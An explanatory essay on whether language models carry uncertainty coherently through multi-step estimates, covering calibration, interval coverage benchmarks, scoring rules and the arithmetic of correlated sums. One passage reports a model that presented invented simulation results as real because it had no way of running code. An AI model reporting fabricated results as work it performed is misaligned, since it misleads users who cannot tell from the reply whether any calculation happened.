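# Do language models propagate uncertainty coherently through multi-step quantitative reasoning?

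## What it means to carry uncertainty through a calculation

Uncertainty propagation means working out how uncertain a result is from how uncertain its inputs are and how those inputs depend on one another. Surveyors do it when they combine measurements, and planners should do it when they add up a budget. Many people now give this work to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model returns a total, a forecast or a risk estimate, often with a range, and researchers have begun to check whether that range follows from the uncertainty in the inputs.

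Someone refitting a kitchen might ask a model for the total cost of demolition, wiring, plumbing, cabinets and flooring, with a 90% interval, a range that should contain the real cost with 90% probability. Nobody can know the wiring bill before the electrician opens the wall, so the most anyone can give is a distribution, which spreads probability over the possible costs. The cost has a 5% chance of falling below the distribution's 5% quantile, and a 90% interval normally runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) similarly uses the 10th and 90th percentiles to bound a central 80% interval. It also gives a reason for asking people about quantiles rather than averages. People shown a lopsided sample tend to place its mean too close to its median (the middle value), but they estimate the median fairly well. Building costs are lopsided too,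 since a job can overrun by far more than it can come in under.

The arithmetic is easier if we ignore the lopsidedness and assume that each of the five items has a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution with a 90% interval of $8,000 to $12,000. The expected total is then $50,000. The width of its interval depends on how the costs are correlated, which the five ranges don't show. Correlation measures how much two quantities tend to be high or low together, on a scale from -1 to 1. If the costs vary independently, a high bill for one item partly cancels a low bill for another, and the interval for the total runs from about $45,500 to $54,500. (For independent costs, the variances, or average squared distances from the mean, add up, but the interval widths do not.) If one contractor sets all five prices and they are perfectly correlated, nothing cancels, and the interval runs from $40,000 to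 $60,000.

Treating correlated prices as independent lowers coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a planner quotes the narrow interval on jobs where prices are perfectly correlated, the final bill will fall inside it about 54% of the time instead of 90%, even though the range for each item was well calibrated.

Software engineers sometimes use the phrase more broadly. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it for passing any signal of uncertainty from one part of a system to another, or to a human reviewer. For the kitchen budget, the older statistical sense is enough.

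### Three demands

To answer the kitchen request well, a model has to meet three requirements. Its ranges for the individual items have to be calibrated, so that 90% intervals contain the true cost about nine times in ten. It has to combine the items correctly, with the right correlations. And its answers have to be coherent, meaning that different routes to the same answer agree. Asking for the total directly should give the same result as asking for the five items and adding them up, and splitting the flooring into tiles and labour should not change the total. A model can add five numbers correctly when told to and still give a different total when asked for the total alone.

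Testing a system this way has a history in cognitive science. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trace it to the neuroscientist David Marr, who pointed out that shoppers expect the same bill whatever order the cashier rings up the items, and that this expectation is one of the laws of arithmetic. We can likewise check a language model's answers against the laws of probability without any theory of how it works inside.

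Coherence alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who is certain that each of the kitchen's five items will cost exactly one dollar, and the whole kitchen five dollars, is coherent, because these beliefs break no rule of probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the similar example of someone who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose 30 out of 100 kitchen jobs go over budget. Asked whether each job will go over budget, a forecaster says 30% every time. Asked whether each job will come in on budget, the same forecaster looks more closely at the details and says 90% for half the jobs and 50% for the rest. Of the first fifty, 45 come in on budget, and of the second fifty, 25 do. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the two probabilities for each job add up to either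 120% or 80%, never 100%. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) give an example of how such a mismatch affects an automated system. A model judges a claim supported with probability 0.7 and, when asked the reverse, unsupported with probability 0.6. A program that accepts any judgment with a probability above 0.5 would accept both.

Calibration also depends on the set of questions as well as the forecaster, which matters when estimates are summed. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model which always states its own average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular question, and that a model calibrated on a whole benchmark may be badly calibrated on parts of it. Intervals have the same problem. Suppose a model's ranges cover 90% of building costs overall,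 but 98% of flooring costs and 70% of wiring costs. The range for the total cost of a job that is mostly wiring will then be too narrow, even if the model adds the costs correctly.

### Checking without the answer

To check calibration, one has to wait until the kitchens are finished, and one needs a lot of kitchens. Coherence requires neither. Andrews and Sarkar could score forecasts of stock returns up to ten years ahead, because the rules relating the forecasts to one another hold whatever the market does. (Incoherent probabilities also let a bettor profit whatever happens, which gives one way of measuring them.)

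When a model's estimates are incoherent, at least one of them must also be inaccurate. Suppose the model puts the expected total at $62,000 when asked directly, but its estimates for the five items add up to $50,000. Whatever the real bill is, at least one of these totals must be off by $6,000 or more, because they are $12,000 apart. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) relies on the same inequality in a test of seven recent models, comparing each direct answer with the one implied by the model's own component judgments. The exact answers were known, and within every model larger gaps went with larger errors. Potash notes that the inequality guarantees part of this link. Agreement between the two answers doesn't show that they are accurate, however, since both may be wrong by the same amount.

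If a model sees all the related questions at once, it can make its answers consistent by simple arithmetic, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) observes of candidate answers shown side by side. For example, it can adjust five percentages until they sum to 100, which shows only that it can add. Stricter tests therefore put each question in a fresh conversation. This is also closer to how people use these systems, since a user who asks for the total may well have asked about the wiring a day earlier in a separate conversation.

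### Which number is the model's answer?

The user with the kitchen plans around the interval in the model's reply, so the tests most relevant to that user examine stated probabilities and intervals. Researchers also use other numbers to measure a model's confidence, and the different measures are easy to confuse.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the main ways to measure a model's confidence with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher did, and it may reply "75%". The researcher can also ask who the director was 100 times and count how often the answer is Fincher, or present the claim as true or false and look up the probability that the next token (the word or piece of a word a model produces at each step) is "True". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived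 Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all three measures and adds a fourth, the hedging phrases a model uses in ordinary prose.

Token probabilities come straight from the network, but they "concern the next token, not the strength of belief", in the words of *Are language models rational?* (2024). For an interval, the probability that the next token is "45" has no obvious bearing on the chance that the kitchen costs more than $45,500. Even for short factual answers, token probabilities change with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models, held each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Measured coherence also depends on how the probabilities are obtained, so a finding of incoherence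 applies to a model and a method together. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of statements and negations, and found that the probabilities for the same pairs missed a sum of 1 by 0.293 on average when read from the first token and by 0.122 when the model stated them.

When a model is asked for the same quantity many times, its answers vary because text generation has a random element. Matta and colleagues stress that reading this spread as uncertainty about the world requires an extra assumption, which usually goes unstated. Someone who asks for the cost of the kitchen 100 times and takes the middle 90 answers as a 90% interval is making that assumption. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) studies the same spread and estimates its quantiles from the network's internal state, without drawing samples.

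For rough numerical estimates, the assumption looks poor. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that repeated estimates of the same quantity share most of their error, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.95. If so, the scatter reflects only the error that isn't shared, and an interval built from it would be between a fifth and a little over half as wide as it should be. In Andrews and Sarkar's main experiments, GPT-OSS-120B usually showed no scatter at all, giving the same answer on all five repeats 95% of the time, but its forecasts were still incoherent.

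Stated confidence is still not a good signal of whether an answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted correctness, and in models without written reasoning, calibrated token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably than the ratings did. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of forecasting models and got better-calibrated probabilities than the models stated. A network may therefore contain usable information about its own reliability that never reaches the reply. But people act on the reply, and many commercial models expose nothing else.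 According to *QuantSightBench* (2026), most research on stated confidence deals with questions that have a fixed set of answers, and the methods do not carry over to quantities such as costs, which call for intervals.

Testing a model's coherence does not require settling whether it believes anything about the kitchen. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that the usual measurements might miss such beliefs even if they exist. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of responses. Matta and colleagues use an ideal, consistent set of beliefs only as a standard for comparison, and note that a model may fail a test either because it has no consistent beliefs or because its answers do not report them faithfully. The difference matters little to the person paying for the kitchen, but it matters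 to anyone trying to fix the model. Ku and colleagues also caution that a failure under one wording may reflect the wording more than a lack of ability.

### Answering unaided, after reasoning, and with code

The same model may have to answer the kitchen question immediately, with no room for arithmetic beyond the answer. Or it may be allowed to write out its working first, as current "reasoning" models do at length, or to write a program, run it and report the output. For a budget, the natural program is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the five costs thousands of times, adds up each set, and takes the interval from the distribution of totals.

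In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared these conditions on a related task, revising probabilities as evidence arrives. They invented worlds containing eight classes of fictional protein and gave each model every probability it needed, so each problem had an exact answer. All five open models they tested did badly when they answered immediately. On average, their final probability for the true class was over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. Three of the models could write out their reasoning, and when allowed to, they came close to the exact answer. Their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

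Then the researchers made the worlds too complicated for any exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, recognised that the problem called for simulation, but it had no means of running one and reported invented results. When given a Python environment, it wrote a sound simulation and matched the ideal reasoner. The invented results are troubling because a user cannot tell from the reply alone whether a "simulated" interval came from a simulation. A test of these systems therefore has to record whether any code ran.

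Written reasoning seems to help less where there is little to calculate. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a forecasting model to answer before reasoning, its answer and confidence were mostly the same as those it would have given afterwards. Potash's results are consistent with this. The gaps between direct and assembled answers were close to zero for all seven models when the question supplied every probability in a self-contained calculation, and generally widened when the models had to form their own numbers from verbal descriptions.

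Most real budgets are of the second sort. Code can do the arithmetic, but a simulation of the kitchen budget still needs five distributions and the correlations among them, which the model has to supply from its own judgment. If the model writes a program that treats the costs as independent when one contractor sets all the prices, the program will return a range of $45,500 to $54,500. The arithmetic will be correct, but the range will be less than half as wide as it should be.

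## Testing intervals for single quantities

In the simplest test, researchers ask a model for an interval for each of many unrelated quantities and count how many of the intervals contain the true value. Psychologists ran this test on people long before anyone ran it on language models, and found that people tend to give intervals too narrow for their stated confidence, an error called overprecision.

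### How narrow people's ranges are

Alpert and Raiffa described the classic experiment in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as an unpublished draft from 1969. Their subjects were students on courses at Harvard Business School who already knew the basics of decision analysis. Each student estimated ten quantities, such as US egg production in 1965, by giving a median, the 25% and 75% quantiles, and two extreme values. One group gave the 1% and 99% quantiles as extremes, so only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside. According to *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), 46% did. A separate group gave the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, so only 0.2% should have fallen outside, but 40% still did.

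Alpert and Raiffa then showed three more groups how badly they had done, urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (fractile is an older word for quantile) and asked them to estimate ten new quantities. The share of true values outside the 1% to 99% range fell from 39% to 23% in two of these groups and from 21% to 9% in the third.

More information doesn't by itself make people's intervals wide enough. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which subjects saw years of past data for each quantity they had to forecast. On 11 of the 14 questions, the true value lay between the historical minimum and maximum, yet the subjects' 98% ranges missed 42% of the time. Expertise may not help either. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked IT professionals and university students about both the IT industry and the university. The experts'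 intervals were centred closer to the truth, which should have made them contain it more often, but they were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

Weather forecasters are the exception. In two experiments covered by the 1976 review, forecasters gave 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature, and 73% and 79% of the temperatures fell inside. The reviewers could not tell whether the forecasters' good calibration came from training, experience or the kind of quantity they were predicting.

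How people are asked for an interval also greatly affects how often it contains the true value. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked some people for an 80% interval as a single range, and others for two separate bounds, one that the true value had a 90% chance of exceeding and one that it had a 90% chance of falling below. Both requests are equivalent, since each leaves a 10% chance at either end. But the single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time, and the pairs of bounds 57% of the time. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) summarises Soll and Klayman's explanation, which is that people who have to produce two estimates draw on more evidence than people who produce one range.

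Other formats help more. Haran, in a dissertation on organisational behaviour, divided the range of possible values into bins and asked for the probability of each. Intervals built from these answers had higher hit rates than those people stated directly. In a 1975 experiment, also in the 1976 review, some people gave quantiles, and 34% of the true values fell outside their intervals when only 2% should have. Others were given particular values and stated the probability that the quantity exceeded each one, and only 5% of the true values fell outside their intervals. So people do not have a single interval in mind that every method of asking will uncover.

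### Building a test for a model

A language model may have memorised the answers to test questions. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by creating new quantities from large public datasets on health, salaries and company finance. It picks up to three conditions at random and asks for the average among the cases that meet them, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury lies within a given range. The answer can be calculated from the data but has probably never been published. A condition is kept only if it shifts the average by at least 5%, so that a model can't simply give the average for the whole population.

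*QuantSightBench* instead uses 1,000 questions whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and it includes only models whose documented training data end before then. One question is by how many million ounces the silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025 (the answer was 117.6).

The tester then asks for intervals at several confidence levels, such as 80%, 90% and 95%, and computes the coverage at each. Comparing the intervals shows whether their width changes with the requested level.

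Coverage has an obvious weakness as a score. A model that puts every building cost between zero and a trillion dollars will have perfect coverage and be of no use to anybody. A model could even get exactly 90% by giving absurdly wide ranges nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time. Researchers therefore also use the Winkler interval score, which charges for width and for misses together:

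score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value falls outside the interval

Here α is the probability left outside the interval, 0.1 for a 90% interval, so each dollar of a miss adds 20 times as much to the score as a dollar of width. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a 90% interval of $8,000 to $12,000 for the cost of wiring a kitchen, and the bill is $13,000. The interval is $4,000 wide and misses by $1,000, so it scores 4,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 24,000. A wider interval of $7,000 to $14,000 would have scored 7,000. If the bill had been $11,000, the narrower interval would have scored better, with 4,000 against 7,000.

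The factor of 20 rewards an honest range. Raising the top of the range by one dollar adds one dollar of width, but it removes 20 dollars of penalty if the bill turns out to be higher still. This lowers the expected score as long as the chance of a higher bill is above 1 in 20. So a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score will set the top of the range at the 95% quantile and, by the same reasoning, the bottom at the 5% quantile.

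When the quantities range from single digits to billions, the largest ones would dominate the average score. *QuantSightBench* therefore applies the score to the logarithms of the quantities, so that misses are measured as ratios rather than differences. On this scale, the $8,000 to $12,000 range scores about 2.0 on the $13,000 bill.

Some tests ask for a whole distribution and need a score to match. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

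CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x, and y is the true value. The bracketed term is 0 below the true value and 1 from there upwards, as F would be for someone who knew the answer. The score adds up the squared gap between F and this term over all values of x. A forecaster who is certain that the wiring will cost $10,000 scores 3,000 on a bill of $13,000, which is the size of the error. One who splits the probability evenly between $10,000 and $14,000 scores 1,000. CRPS measures accuracy and suitable width together, so we can't tell from a poor score alone which was lacking.

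### Coverage falls short everywhere

None of the 11 models tested in *QuantSightBench* produced 90% intervals that contained the true value at least 90% of the time, even with a tool for searching news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the true values for quantities between 1 and 10, but most contained less than 65% for quantities above 100,000.

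Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much worse coverage. They asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious or the prevalence of high blood pressure in a given country. The models' 95% intervals contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time.

Some of the same models, or closely related ones, appear in both studies. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained the true value for 42.6% of the population statistics, while its 90% intervals contained it for between 65% and 73% of the news questions, depending on how long the model reasoned. A model's result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on other kinds of questions, such as those about kitchens.

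The wording may explain part of the gap. Hobor and colleagues asked for a percentage "and a 95% confidence interval". Statisticians often use that phrase for the sampling error of a survey, which is tiny when thousands of people have answered. A model that interpreted it that way would give a very narrow range even if its estimate were uncertain. *QuantSightBench* asked for a prediction interval for a future number, which is harder to misread.

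Intervals also miss because they are centred on the wrong values. On questions from a large US health survey, the models' median estimate of a prevalence was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Narrow intervals around estimates that far off will nearly always miss. Better knowledge would therefore raise coverage even if the widths stayed the same. The narrow widths are still a fault, because a forecaster who knows little about health surveys should give wide ranges.

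Researchers can also compare a model's whole distribution with data. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, for a prior (the probability distribution someone holds before seeing any data) on each of 178 statistics. They compared each prior with an estimate from a few randomly drawn cases, such as five patients or five job advertisements, and concluded that a prior was about as good as an estimate from five cases.

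The results varied widely by subject. The centre of o4-mini's prior was more accurate than a five-case estimate 74% of the time on health, 51% on company finance and 37% on salaries. Against a 30-case estimate, the figures were 38%, 51% and 9%. The company finance figure probably didn't change because a few huge companies distort any small sample. The priors did worse when the researchers scored the entire distribution. Of 18 combinations of model and subject, only one had a lower average CRPS than five random cases, and the difference was 1%. GPT-4o's average on salaries was more than three times the five-case score.

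Even so, the priors were often a useful starting point. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's prior with data on 30 companies, the result was closer to the truth than the data alone 82% of the time. Someone who can get even a few real quotes for the wiring should probably start with the model's range and adjust it using the quotes.

### Asking for more confidence

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) examines how models' intervals change as the requested confidence level rises. Its benchmark, FermiEval, uses rough-estimate questions from Science Olympiad contests, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is the nearest power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the model gives its interval in whole powers of ten. The main results come from small, cheap models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

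On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the right answer about 65% of the time, and coverage hardly rose with the confidence level requested. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The questions and answers are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but that would raise coverage. Rounding in the answer format is a more serious concern because it could explain some of the failure to rise. For example, a model that is fairly sure of its answer might otherwise give an interval extending 0.8 powers of ten either side at the 90% level and 1.3 at the 99% level, but both round to 1.

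Larger models from late 2025 do respond to the confidence level. *QuantSightBench* compared 80%, 90% and 95% intervals from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All three models widened their intervals as the level rose, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew with the level. When the prompt didn't state a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and its average log score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. People who ask for "a rough range" can expect a narrower one than they'd get by asking for 90%.

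### Size, reasoning and search

Larger and newer models tend to do better. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6% of the true values, compared with 9.5% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whose typical error was also about four times as large. In *QuantSightBench*, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors.

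The evidence on reasoning effort is mixed. Hobor and colleagues ran nine reasoning models at low, medium and high effort where the settings allowed. In the pooled results, intervals widened with effort, but neither coverage nor accuracy changed significantly. *QuantSightBench* reports that coverage rose between low and high effort by about seven points for Claude Opus 4.5, about three for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Differences of a point or two could be chance on a benchmark this size, so only the Opus gain looks substantial, and it still left coverage 17 points below the target.

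Comparing errors between effort levels can easily mislead when a model leaves many questions unanswered. Hobor and colleagues found that DeepSeek's reasoning model had a typical error of 6% at low effort and 24% at high effort. But at low effort the model reached its token limit without answering 89% of the questions, and the ones it did answer were easier.

Access to search raised coverage in *QuantSightBench*, most for the weaker models, but in a small trial by Hobor and colleagues it increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. The results may differ because of the type of question. News articles often contain recent figures for the quantity being forecast, whereas the share of Germans with an extreme personality score is unlikely to be on any web page, and a search will turn up misleading related numbers.

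### More recent models

Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and coverage figures for the models of late 2026 are hard to find. *CausalDS* (July 2026) tested twelve models as data analysts. Its tasks included estimating the effect of one variable on another and giving a 95% interval. Interval calibration was the weakest area for every model. Of the intervals that missed the true value, 72% were in about the right place but too narrow. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (October 2026) found that wider 80% intervals generally went with larger errors, as they did for every model in *QuantSightBench*. Models therefore tend to give wider intervals to their less reliable estimates, though not wide enough.

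Other recent tests measure confidence in a single answer, which is a different skill. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on research questions. On the standard version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all its answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of 98.5%, and was right 83% of the time. Where Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, its average was 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was highly overconfident about which open mathematical conjectures it could settle, although it tended to give higher probabilities to those it did settle. Fable 5's result shows that a recent model can be well calibrated on some questions, but this may not carry over to intervals, because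 people perform very differently on the two tasks.

A result from *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) hints that the format matters for models as well. Models forecast events in simulated worlds, which researchers can replay to learn how likely each event really was. On 300 yes-or-no questions about events with an average probability of 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. So models give an unlikely outcome too much probability when asked about it directly, while their intervals leave unlikely outcomes too little. Some of the excess comes from the choice of questions, since anyone's forecasts will look too high on events picked for being improbable. But people show the same reversal. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) describes a study by Tversky and Kahneman in which people's 80% intervals contained the truth about 52% of the time. Other people, asked for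 the odds that the true value lay beyond a given number, gave odds that were too cautious.

### A view through a tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose that a "perception tunnel" explains the flat coverage in FermiEval. Under this hypothesis, a model has in some sense inferred a full distribution for the answer, but on each query it treats a slice of that distribution as the whole. The slice's position is random, but it always contains the same share of the probability.

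Suppose the slice holds 65% of the probability. On one query it might run from the 10% quantile of the full distribution to the 75% quantile. If the user requests a 90% interval, the model trims 5% of the slice's probability from each end, so the interval contains 0.90 × 65% = 58.5% of the full distribution. At the 99% level it contains 64.4%, and at the 99.8% level 64.9%. Coverage rises by only six points between the 90% and 99% levels and can never exceed 65%. The small models' results were close to this pattern. The hypothesis also implies that coverage should fall further short of the requested level as that level rises, as it did in *QuantSightBench*.

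If this is right, asking many times should recover the missing tails, because the slice falls in a different place each time, but simply averaging the endpoints won't recover them. If the slice covers 65% of the full distribution and the model is asked for a 90% interval, the lower ends are spread evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% quantiles of the full distribution, with an average near the 21% quantile. The upper ends average near the 79% quantile. The interval between these averages contains 58.5% of the distribution, no more than a single reply does. Epstein and colleagues propose taking the 5% quantile of all the lower ends and the 95% quantile of all the upper ends. In this example, the new lower end is 5% of the way from 3.25% to 38.25%, which is the 5% quantile of the full distribution, and the new upper end is likewise the 95% quantile. They prove that the method works for a slice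 of any size, so the size doesn't need to be known, but they report no experiment with it.

Such an experiment would also be a good test of the hypothesis, which could fail in several ways. First, the intervals might barely change between queries. A model that gave the same interval every time would also show flat coverage, and repeated queries would add no information. The earlier finding that GPT-OSS-120B usually gave identical forecasts on five repeats suggests this could happen, though those were point forecasts of stock returns. Second, the intervals might mostly widen and narrow around a fixed centre, whereas under the hypothesis both ends should move up and down together. Third, the size of the slice implied by the scatter might differ from the size implied by the plateau in coverage.

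Even if pooling worked perfectly, it would recover only the distribution that the model had inferred, which may itself be too narrow or in the wrong place. Epstein and colleagues have some evidence on this from GPT-4o-mini, whose token probabilities they could read. They built intervals from the probabilities the model gave to each possible power of ten, and coverage at the 90% level rose to 85%. So the model's probabilities reflected more uncertainty than its replies did. At the 99% level, however, coverage was still only 90%. The average Winkler score at the 90% level also got worse, from 27.9 to 33.3, because the wider intervals added more to the score than the better coverage took off.

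A simple statistical correction, fitted on questions with known answers, brought coverage close to the target both in FermiEval and in the study by Hobor and colleagues.

### Is it the same error that people make?

The studies used different questions and confidence levels, so their coverage figures are hard to compare. A rough comparison is possible by assuming that errors are normally distributed around zero and estimating how wide the intervals were as a fraction of the width needed to reach their stated confidence levels.

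| Source | Who answered | Level requested | Coverage | Width as a share of width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | Business students | 98% | 54% | about 0.3 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | People in general | 90% | about 50% | about 0.4 |
| Lichtenstein and colleagues | Weather forecasters | 75% | 73% and 79% | about 1 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Small models of 2024–25 | 99% | about 65% | about 0.4 |
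| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven models of 2025 | 95% | 9% to 44% | 0.06 to 0.3 |
| *QuantSightBench* | Eleven models of 2025–26 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | 0.5 to 0.8 |

By this measure, the small models were about as overprecise as the business students, and the best models in *QuantSightBench* did considerably better than either. But the students didn't answer the news questions, which may have been easier.

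The small models' errors also follow a similar pattern to people's. For both, coverage barely rises when the requested confidence is close to 100%, and intervals are wider where errors are larger, but not by enough. Block and Harper found this shortfall in width when they asked people for 50% ranges. 49% of the ranges contained the true value for familiar quantities, such as the height of a soft-drink can, but only 29% did for unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore, even though people gave much wider ranges for those.

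Similar errors can have different causes, and psychologists haven't settled what causes this one in people. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people anchor on a best guess, then move too little away from it in either direction. If so, making people write down a best guess first should leave their ranges as narrow as before, or narrower. When Block and Harper tried this, overconfidence went down. The perception tunnel is a different idea, about which part of a distribution the model works from. Block and Harper's experiment would be easy to run on a language model by asking for a best guess before the range on half the questions.

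Greater knowledge seems to affect the intervals of people and models differently. McKenzie's experts knew more than the students but also gave narrower ranges, so their coverage was the same. Claude Opus 4.5 had greater knowledge than Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than four times its coverage. If that trend has continued, the models of late 2026 should give better intervals than any in the table, but testing this would require new questions whose answers the models had not memorised.

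## Testing sums and products of uncertain quantities

If a model gives ranges for the five items in a kitchen budget, a tester can use a fairly short calculation to work out what its range for the total should look like. The calculation uses the model's own ranges for the items, so it can test whether the total is consistent with them even when they are too narrow.

### Adding

Consider the wiring and the plumbing. On any particular job each bill differs from its expected value, the wiring by some amount a and the plumbing by b, so their total differs from its expected value by a + b. The square of that difference is

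(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Averaging each term over all the ways the job might turn out gives the variance

Var(total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two costs (the square roots of their variances) and ρ is their correlation. If the bills are unrelated, the positive and negative values of ab cancel on average and the last term disappears. If expensive wiring tends to come with expensive plumbing, ab is mostly positive and the total varies more.

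With more items there is one such term for every pair. If n items all have the same standard deviation σ, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes

Var(total) = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For bell-shaped distributions, the width of a 90% interval is proportional to the standard deviation, so the same formula works on widths. Measured in hundreds of dollars, each item in the kitchen has an expected cost of 100 and an interval of 80 to 120, or 100 ± 20. The total is then 500 ± 20 × √(5 × [1 + 4ρ]). That is 455 to 545 with independent costs, 423 to 577 with a correlation of 0.5, and 400 to 600 with perfect correlation. Adding up the five lower ends and the five upper ends gives the same range as perfect correlation.

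Even a weak correlation of 0.2 widens the interval to 440 to 560, a third wider than for independent costs. The effect grows with the number of items because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of items. For 50 items of the same kind, the total would be accurate to about 3% either way if the costs were independent, but only to about 9% with a correlation of 0.2.

Splitting an estimate into smaller items can make it look more precise than it is. Suppose a planner splits each of the five items into ten smaller ones, gives each a range of 20% either way, and combines all 50 as if they were independent. The range for the whole kitchen shrinks from about 9% either way to 3%, although the planner has learned nothing new about its cost. Either the small items need wider percentage ranges than the large ones, or their costs are correlated, and usually both are true.

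### Multiplying

Rough estimates more often involve products. To estimate how much food a city's restaurants throw away, we might multiply the number of restaurants by the meals each one serves and the waste per meal. Suppose the 90% interval for each factor runs from a third of the best guess to three times the best guess. Multiplying the three upper ends gives 27 times the best guess for the product. But if the factors are independent, the chance that all three exceed their upper ends is only 1 in 8,000.

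Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the formula for sums applies. On the log scale, each factor's range extends ln 3 ≈ 1.10 either way. If the three factors are independent, the range of the sum of their logarithms extends √3 × 1.10 ≈ 1.90 either way. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of e^1.90 ≈ 6.7 either way, not the 27 that multiplying the three ranges would give. This assumes that each factor's distribution is bell-shaped on the log scale. With a correlation of 0.5 between the factors, the uncertainty would be about 15-fold.

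When one uncertain quantity is divided by another, positive correlation instead narrows the uncertainty of the result, because the errors they share cancel. If total waste and total meals are each uncertain by a factor of 3, waste per meal is uncertain by a factor of 4.7 when they are independent, but only by a factor of 3 when their correlation is 0.5.

A distribution that is symmetrical on the log scale has a mean above its median, because its values extend much further above the median than below it. For a single factor with threefold uncertainty, the mean is 1.25 times the median. For the product of three such independent factors, the mean is nearly twice the median. Multiplying the three medians therefore underestimates the expected amount of waste by about half.

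### Why the ends of intervals don't add up

Expected values add whatever the correlations, but quantiles generally don't. Suppose each of five bills has a 5% chance of exceeding 120. Unless the bills rise and fall together, the chance that their total exceeds 600 is much lower than 5%, so 600 is too high for the 95% quantile of the total.

Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, give the size of the gap for bell-shaped distributions:

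sum of the quantiles − quantile of the sum = z × (sum of the standard deviations − standard deviation of the sum)

For the 95% quantile, z is 1.645. With independent kitchen costs, the gap is 1.645 × (60.8 − 27.2) ≈ 55, which matches the difference between 600 and 545. Investors call this reduction in standard deviation, from 60.8 to 27.2, the benefit of diversification.

Hu and Kang also prove that, except at the median, summing two or more independent bell-shaped quantities does not preserve quantiles in general. Only trivial operations do, such as rescaling a single quantity or adding a constant to it. The quantiles add up at every level only if the quantities rise and fall together, so that whenever one is at its 80% quantile, all the others are at theirs.

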